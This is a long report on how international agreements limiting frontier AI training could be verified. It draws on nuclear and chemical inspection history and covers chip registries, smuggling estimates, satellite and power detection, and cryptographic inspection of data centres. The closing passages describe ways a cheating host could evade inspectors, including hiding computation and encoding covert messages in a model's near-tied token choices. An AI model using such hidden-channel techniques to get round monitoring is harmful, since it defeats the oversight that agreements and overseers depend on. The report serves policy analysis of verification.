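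IAEA members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further, optional agreement. States that sign it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. In 2024, 137 states had the protocol in force, and the IAEA could conclude for 75 of them that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Argentina, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, all G20 members, had not brought the protocol into force.

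Iraq also showed that governments can ignore inspectors who are right. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. A state accused of a secret AI project might reasonably ask whether a clean inspection would protect it.

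### After detection: North Korea and Iran

Inspectors caught North Korea early. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, once. Samples from its laboratory indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze its main reactor from 1994 to 2002, with IAEA inspectors watching. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments knew about the problem for the thirteen years between the referral and the test, but could not agree on, or would not risk, a response that removed it.

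The IAEA took longer to reach a finding on Iran. It began investigating uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites in 2018, and its Board declared Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the Board then put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before voting to do so on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

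Iran's foreign ministry says the attacks caused its supposed non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain the finding of June 2025, which came before them, but they do help explain why inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026 nobody outside Iran could say where all of it was. Western governments complained that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA (2026) reminded Tehran that it aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of such material within a month.

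The strikes on Iran wrecked enrichment plants and left the outside world knowing little about what the country still had. Governments that threaten to bomb data centres to enforce an AI treaty would run a similar risk, and an AI model is far easier to move than a stock of uranium.

Iran had also accepted much closer inspection under a 2015 deal that limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67%. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but this did not stop the United States from leaving the deal in 2018 and restoring sanctions.

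### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry that is mostly private. By July 2023, its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. The OPCW also routinely inspects commercial chemical plants, and made about 240 of these visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

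Any OPCW member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site anywhere in another member's territory, even if the site is not routinely inspected, and the accused member cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to within 12 hours. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

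No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection of another member. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, might face a retaliatory demand, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Without a challenge inspection, declarations and routine visits removed most of a known arsenal but did not find everything Syria had kept back.

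The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and because the convention has no verification body, no inspectors had the right to check. A defector described the programme to British intelligence in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the deaths in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

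Inspectors might have struggled even with a right of entry because, as Daley notes, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, which failed in 2001 after the United States rejected it. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls. All three would probably come up again with AI.

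### Two rivals who let each other in

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted each other's inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and fewer later. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, to check what left the factories. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile with a stage that resembled one from a banned missile, so the Americans were allowed to X-ray outgoing containers.

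Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. American intelligence later found the Russian missile that Washington gave as its reason for leaving the treaty. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year, and they carried out 328 in total before the pandemic halted inspections in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

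The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are in one respect a closer precedent for AI than the IAEA, because they required both powers to accept inspections. The NPT exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, from the full safeguards it requires of other states, and they accept IAEA inspections only at sites they offer. The most important sites to inspect for frontier AI are in the United States and China. However, missile limits were easier to verify than AI limits would be, because missiles are large and have few uses besides war. China has also never accepted an inspection arrangement with the United States like the one Moscow accepted.

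### Would the IAEA's tools work on AI?

Many people have proposed an "IAEA for AI", usually meaning a whole new agency. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) instead considers what each of 24 IAEA tools would look like for AI. She assesses technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and how soon someone could build each tool, and discusses three of them in detail.

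| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source database, which collects news, papers, images and trade reports for analysts to sort | A public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and incidents | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reporting, in which states share more than they must | Developers publish compute use, incidents and audit results | Medium: companies must be willing |
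| Physical inventory listing, an itemised account of a facility's nuclear material | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low: no body exists with the power to demand it |

The database would work for AI almost unchanged. Voluntary reporting would need adapting because companies would report instead of states. The hardware inventory would not work yet, for political rather than technical reasons. Companies can count their chips, but the authority an inventory needs does not exist, though a treaty could create it.

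Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much cheating it would catch. A database of published material is cheap, but a government hiding a training run would try not to publish anything about it. The inventory got the lowest rating, though it would be much more useful for checking a limit on compute. Her best idea may be to copy the way the IAEA compares what states report, what inspectors find and what others publish. A false declaration would then have to match several independent sources to go undetected.

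Nuclear inspectors can measure isotopes and find traces of nuclear material, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities leave nothing comparable behind. Chips are a better target for inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that, like nuclear material, they are countable and expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. But they are harder to detect from a distance than nuclear material. Models can also be downloaded once they are released, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds no close nuclear parallel for a released model.

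Dual use is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons need about 90%, so an inspector can learn a lot about a state's intentions by measuring enrichment. Inspectors can't infer intentions from a count of chips, because the same chips are used for training and inference. NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, considers it a category error to apply arms control's method of counting and capping to a general-purpose technology. That is a strong objection to counting chips as if they were warheads, but a weaker one to asking for notice of very large training runs.

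AI inspectors would have fewer declared sites to cover than nuclear inspectors do. If 275 inspectors can cover 1,300 nuclear locations, a smaller team could probably cover the data centres that can train a frontier model. However, developers may learn to spread a training run across many smaller sites.

The speed of AI progress is a strong reason to doubt the comparison with nuclear inspections. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an AI agency could likewise start small and grow. But the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and the amount of plutonium in a bomb had not changed much in that time. A compute threshold goes out of date faster. If developers halved the compute needed for a given model every year, after three years a run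 of 10^25 FLOP could produce a model that had once taken 8 × 10^25. Inspectors could then report full compliance even though the threshold no longer restricted much.

Private ownership need not prevent inspections, since the OPCW already inspects private plants under national laws that require companies to admit it. But frontier AI developers are unusually powerful, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. AI companies also have more to lose from an inspection than chemical manufacturers do, because their main asset would fit on a few hard drives.

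### Assurance and secrecy

This fear of losing secrets is central to the argument of Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University. Daley imagines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check compliance, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. But this information would also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

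To protect its secrets, the inspected state restricts what the monitor can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, as opponents of a full nuclear test ban did when they argued that the Soviets could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Stricter checks expose more secrets, so the state restricts access again. AI can worsen this cycle because better software can infer more from the same data, including data collected years earlier. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make an agreement harder to reach.

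The missile treaties suggest that rivals can sometimes escape this circle. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, tolerated inspectors at Votkinsk for thirteen years. But those inspectors X-rayed missile stages to answer a narrow question, while a data centre mixes permitted and forbidden work on the same machines. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a state has complied and that let the state check what data the systems have collected. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, but he admits that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile government.

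He also thinks governments would accept an agreement to give warning more readily than a cap on capability. Under a cap, a state must give up a model it wants, whereas a warning agreement lets it go on developing as long as it declares its large runs. Cheating on a warning agreement would mainly gain it surprise, and because that is a smaller gain, the cheating would be easier to deter.

Both sides want warning only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent, and Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists. The warning must also arrive before the training run ends.

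Governments can test monitoring methods before they agree on what to limit. An international Group of Scientific Experts began work on detecting nuclear explosions in 1976, and its ideas went into the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which extended the ban to underground tests. The treaty has not entered into force, but its network of monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Daley doubts that governments can take twenty years to do the same for AI, and proposes short rounds of trials in which governments, laboratories and chipmakers find out what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly it does so and what sensitive information it reveals.

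## Could a state hide the chips or the data centre?

An agreement to declare large training runs, like the one Daley imagines, fails if a state can carry them out on secret computers. Whether it can depends first on how many chips it would have to hide and for how long.

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can do per second, times the share of that speed it reaches in practice, times the length of the run. The earlier example was a 10^26 FLOP run on Nvidia H100s, working at 40% of their top speed of 10^15 FLOP a second. On 10,000 chips, that run takes 10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. On 100,000 chips, it takes 29 days. At roughly 1.4 kW a chip, including cooling and other overheads, 10,000 chips would draw 14 MW and 100,000 would draw 140 MW.

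The H100 is now an old chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, expects Nvidia to ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. On paper, the average new chip therefore has about 3.9 times the computing power of an H100. The figures in the table are based on an assumed draw of 2.5 kW for each average new chip, including overheads.

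| Hidden chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 289 days | 14 MW |
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 140 MW |
| 2,600 average Nvidia chips of 2026 | 285 days | 6.5 MW |
| 10,000 average Nvidia chips of 2026 | 74 days | 25 MW |
| 100,000 average Nvidia chips of 2026 | 7 days | 250 MW |

A state can use fewer chips if it is willing to wait, but a longer run gives other governments more time to notice. With the 20% monthly chance of detection used earlier, they would have an 88% chance of catching a nine-and-a-half-month run. If the site were small enough to cut the monthly chance to 5%, their chance of catching the same run would fall to 39%.

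### Why a fixed threshold decays

Better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for a given model faster than the yearly halving assumed earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about a ninth of that, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in two years.

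Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt also improves about 1.6 times a year. Together with better algorithms, this would cut the electricity needed for a given capability by a factor of 4.8 a year, or 23 over two years. After two years, a 6 MW site could do what takes 140 MW today. The estimate for algorithms is from 2024, and progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

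How much this matters depends on what the agreement is for. If governments worry only about the most capable models of the day, they can focus on the developers with the most compute, who also benefit from better algorithms and will probably stay ahead. If they worry about a particular ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, they have to keep lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve, which adds more sites to check.

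The size of the site inspectors would have to find depends on the training limit, and proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, four of which would ban training above a stated limit. The limits range from 10^24 FLOP, in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, to 10^27 FLOP. In 289 days, a state could reach the lower limit with 100 H100s in something the size of a shipping container, but it would need 100,000 H100s and a large industrial site to reach the higher one. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s.

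### Computing that a training threshold misses

Most thresholds were designed for pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Developers then improve the model in further runs, called post-training. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Generating these attempts is inference, which is also how a company serves its customers, so the two can look much alike from outside. The rules also have to specify whether separate runs count together. Three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the same model would each stay below a threshold of 10^26, but they add up to 1.2 × 10^26. The draft treaty gives post-training its own limit of 10^23 FLOP.

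A state that already has a dangerous model only needs to run it, which is called inference, and can get better results by letting it work for longer on each task. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Scher and Thiergart point out that people can run small models on a laptop, so if a small model became dangerous enough to need controlling, inspectors might have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and Thiergart would much rather stop such a model during pre-training, when it still needs a lot of chips.

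In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model's training run can stay well below the threshold because much of the learning was already done when the larger model was trained. To count the larger model's compute as well, inspectors would have to know where the training data came from, which they can't learn by counting chips.

Finally, a developer can spread one training run over many sites. Google trained its first Gemini models in several data centres at once. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that others would learn to do this over slower connections, although most of the evidence then came from small experiments. They describe splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. If splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, the extra cost would do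 little to deter a government that badly wanted the model.

Splitting the run across 20 sites also creates a risk for the state, since other governments need to find only one of them. If they had a 10% chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 2% a site, the chance would fall to 33%. They might also misjudge the purpose of a site they found, because its 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP on their own.

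### Following the chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to track AI chips rather than search for data centres, because the chips come from fewer than 20 factories. A search for data centres would have to include small sites, since training can be distributed across them. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some hold classified government networks that no state would open to foreign inspectors.

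Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. Governments would have to keep monitored chips from breaking the rules, send all new chips to monitored sites, and find any chips that are already hidden. They asked how small a facility could be before each task became unmanageable. They think the search for hidden chips would fail first, while monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would still work for small facilities, though at greater cost. Most of the proposals they reviewed cover the monitoring of known chips, which happens inside declared data centres, in more detail than the search for hidden ones.

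If every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Tracking new chips looks feasible today because production relies on few companies. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to produce them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now, and in the worst case governments could halt production at the known factories.

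Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It had matched only 15% to a particular facility, though it looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. Many of these probably belong to universities and small companies. But even a 95% complete accounting could miss enough chips for a large training run, since a million H100s in one place could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

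The chips Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026 alone would provide about as much computing power as all the world's AI chips did at the end of 2025, so a registry that covered only new chips would cover a large share of the total within a year or two. Old chips would still be enough for a secret project, however, especially as better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs.

China makes some of its own chips, which Taiwanese production records would not cover. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, produced about 800,000 chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 output will have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's own output. Although that is a small amount in the competition between China and the United States, it is a large amount for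 a verification regime to miss, because it would be enough for eight sites, each with the computing power of 100,000 H100s.

The main limit on Huawei's chip production is high-bandwidth memory, much of which it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. Estimating production by counting this memory would miss about half of Huawei's chips in 2026, because they are a model that appears to use a more ordinary kind of memory. Reliable figures would require access to the Chinese factories.

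### What smuggling does to the count

Smuggling adds a larger uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch's researchers began with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and used a range of 10% to 80%, with a central value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a central estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. A second method, which multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell, gave about 700,000. The two results are not fully independent because both methods use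 some of the same cases and press reports.

Other people have tried to count smuggled chips from public evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but its researchers thought the data was probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs offices can record the same shipment differently.

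Suppose China had joined an agreement at the end of 2025 and declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents. On Epoch's figures, that could have been everything it had if smuggling was at the low end of the estimated range, but it would have left out about 1.3 million if smuggling was at the high end. A gap wouldn't prove that Beijing was lying. Epoch notes that selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and the government may not know who has bought them all. The owners would also have a reason to keep quiet if declaring a chip gave American prosecutors evidence of how it got to China. An agreement might have to offer them an amnesty to get an honest count.

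### Registries, spot checks and location signals

Counting production shows how many chips exist, but governments also have to check that the chips stay where their owners say they are. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for measures that the United States could introduce within about a year and rated each one. They favour methods that companies or private auditors can carry out, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, has a small budget and outdated technology.

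| Measure | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a sample of chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low |
| Inspect the data centre in person | Established | High |
| Inspect it through fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium |
| Have staff carry a camera where an auditor directs | Relatively established | Medium |
| Ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips | Novel | High |
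| Estimate a chip's location from signal delays | Novel | High |
| Check more thoroughly who the customer is | Established | Medium |
| Audit exporters' customer checks | Relatively established | Medium |
| Compare the declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low |
| Audit the computing power that cloud companies provide | Novel | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a "high" score does not mean a measure is hard to cheat. In-person inspection has the top score for effectiveness, but in 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server-maker Super Micro with a scheme that allegedly deceived inspectors. They allegedly showed inspectors replica servers with copied labels after the real ones had gone to China, and one is accused of posing as an assistant from a law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check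 people's identities and confirm that the machines work. Video is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate it live.

Random return requests would let the agency check chips without a visit. It would choose serial numbers from a central registry, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip that had secretly left the country would be hard to bring back in time. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056).

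A small random sample can reveal that many chips are missing. If 10% of the 100,000 chips at a site were missing, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including one of them. If 1% were missing, the sample would have to be about 300 for the same chance. If only 100 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of including one. A sample of any size would miss chips that had never been in the registry.

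Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers using a secret key that only it should have. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network traffic may have delayed it. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the chips' software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

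The method works only when a chip is running and connected, so it can't track one in a crate or a warehouse. Someone who controlled the network or a trusted server could also distort the measurements, and someone who extracted the chip's key could make another machine respond in its place. Chips in a hidden data centre would not respond, so inspectors would know that certain chips were missing but not where they had gone.

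Avellar and Grunewald think that location checks could be in place within about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four. Much of the difference comes from whom they expect to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald are mainly concerned with smugglers and their customers, and consider a check useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. Scher and Thiergart imagine a government that holds the chips and is willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors. They want verification to make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times longer, and they doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from such an opponent. Scher and Thiergart's assumption is more appropriate for an agreement between the United States and China.

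They apply this demanding standard to three aims: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not taking part in a large training run, and confirming that a safety test examines the right model. Locating chips is the closest to being ready. They think governments with enough political will could set up a registry and begin inspections within a year, whereas most of the more technical methods need years of development. More access can often make up for missing technology, so inspectors who can enter a building and count chips don't need to wait for better hardware.

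### Looking for the building

Chips outside any registry still need a building, electricity and cooling, which can reveal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller, assuming each H100-equivalent uses about 1 kW.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Similar buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units | Other data centres, some factories and cryptocurrency mines |
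| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | Millions of businesses |

States can use satellites to look for cooling equipment without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their 10 MW detection limit comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

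Those results also assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. The researchers think a state would have difficulty concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that other governments couldn't rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000. Even 10,000 would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP within ten months.

Even a site that analysts have found can be hard to measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found that company announcements did not always match the images. Satellite images show construction, power equipment and cooling well, but they can't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combined satellite images with company statements to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for its computers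 and computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The same 170 MW could run more than 120,000 actual H100s, or newer Nvidia chips with far more computing power in total. An analyst who guessed the wrong chip could therefore badly misjudge the site's computing power, even after assessing the building correctly.

Thermal images can help show whether a site is in use. SatVu, a British company that sells them, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its satellites can detect when a data centre starts running, often before its owner announces it. The images have a resolution of 3.5 metres, which is enough to pick out a large building but not a rack of servers. Heat also doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

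Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to investigate each one, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. The bigger weakness is that the records belong to electricity companies. Foreign inspectors would need the cooperation of the state they suspected, and a site with its own power supply might not appear in the records.

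Small data centres are a problem even when nobody hides them. Epoch AI told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that the many data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing power. It also acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses the computers inside, because some rental deals are secret.

### Spies and whistleblowers

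People who work on a secret project can reveal things that camera footage can't show, including what the chips are for. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower schemes and staff interviews among the more promising methods, partly because they work for almost any kind of rule and have been used in other agreements. They also suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of people who know how to build frontier models or advanced chips, since a secret programme would need some of them. A sudden change in where these people worked or what they published might be an early clue, though monitoring them would be a serious intrusion on people who had done nothing wrong.

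Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages, hacked documents and reports from informants, and they can start without a treaty. But if a government keeps its evidence secret to protect a source, other governments have reason to be sceptical. The most useful tip for inspectors would often be one they could check themselves, such as the address of a building.

Insiders are least likely to help where the other methods are also weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Workers in authoritarian states also take a far greater risk by speaking out. A promise of protection means little to them unless another country will take in their families too. Insiders may also speak out too late. The defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme came forward 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the ban, whereas 100,000 H100s could finish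 a forbidden training run in a month.

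## How could inspectors check a declared data centre without learning its secrets?

Foreign inspectors can enter a declared data centre and count the chips, but the count doesn't show what the chips are doing. The host could reveal this by handing over its records, but it has good reason to refuse. The records include the weights of its best models, which a rival could copy and run, and the training code and data, which would help the rival build better ones. The same machines may also be doing military work.

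The inspecting state wants to know that no forbidden computation ran at the site, while the host must keep its weights, algorithms, data and military use secret. Neither trusts hardware the other made, because the maker could build in a hidden way to spy on the user or falsify what the hardware reports.

Inspectors have to find out whether the host did the work it declared, and whether its chips did anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors that RAND released before formal peer review, treats these as separate goals because a host that wants to cheat will exploit the weaker check. Finding undeclared sites and testing whether a declared model behaves safely are separate tasks.

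### An inspection, step by step

Suppose a host has to account for 90 days of work at a site with 100,000 H100s. It declares one training run of 10^26 FLOP and says the chips spent the rest of the time processing customers' queries.

Before the run starts, the host feeds its training code, data and settings into a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one letter produces a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The host gives the inspectors the hash and keeps the file. During the run, it does the same with regular snapshots of the model. If it later loads a file onto a computer that the inspectors trust, the computer can use the hash to confirm that the file is unchanged. This method, called a cryptographic commitment, stops the host from altering the files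 later without being detected, but the host could still have hashed false files in the first place.

Inspectors also need evidence that the host didn't write. A network tap, a device attached to a cable, can copy or hash the data passing through it. A sensor can measure how much current a chip draws. Some chips can sign a statement of what they ran (called attestation), but inspectors then have to trust the chips.

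Once the host has committed to its records, the inspectors pick segments of the run at random, perhaps 300 out of 100,000, and have them recomputed. For each one, the host supplies the code, the data and the snapshot from the start of the segment. A computer then redoes the work and compares its result with the next snapshot. A host might fake segments to cover time its chips spent on something else. If it faked 1% of them, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one fake. At 10^21 FLOP per segment, 1,000 H100s could recompute all 300 in about nine days.

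The recomputation happens in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply the computers and guard them against tampering. The host controls the room and everything that leaves it, and can search people on their way out and line the room with metal to block radio signals. The computers report only whether each segment passed. Three hundred yes-or-no answers contain at most 300 bits, whereas a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion, so nobody could steal the model through the test results. Even a single answer can be sensitive, for example if it reveals whether the site does military work, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

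Finally, the inspectors compare the declared work with what the site could have done. If its chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they could have done about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the inspectors confirm the training run and another 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of work for customers, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 13% of the total, is unaccounted for. The gap could be due to idle or broken chips, or to a secret training run.

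The gap also depends on the assumed efficiency of 40%. At 35%, the site's capacity would be 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP and nothing would be missing. A host could therefore hide work by making its declared jobs look less efficient than they were. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved research problem. They think measuring chips from outside suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. At a site of this size, though, 10% of a year's computing would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

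### When the same calculation gives different answers

AI chips can give different answers to the same sum, which complicates comparing the recomputed results with the originals. The chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each step rounds back down, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the software version and on how many requests it is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, with deliberate randomness switched off.

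Karvonen and colleagues propose that inspectors compare a model's answers statistically, because requiring an exact match could lead them to accuse honest hosts. A language model normally picks each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random, so the host and the inspectors use the same random numbers. More than 98% of the tokens then matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. About 300 tokens were enough to reveal a host that had secretly substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. A cheat could still use the remaining variation to hide messages in a model's answers, for example by letting one of two nearly tied tokens stand for 0 and the other for 1.

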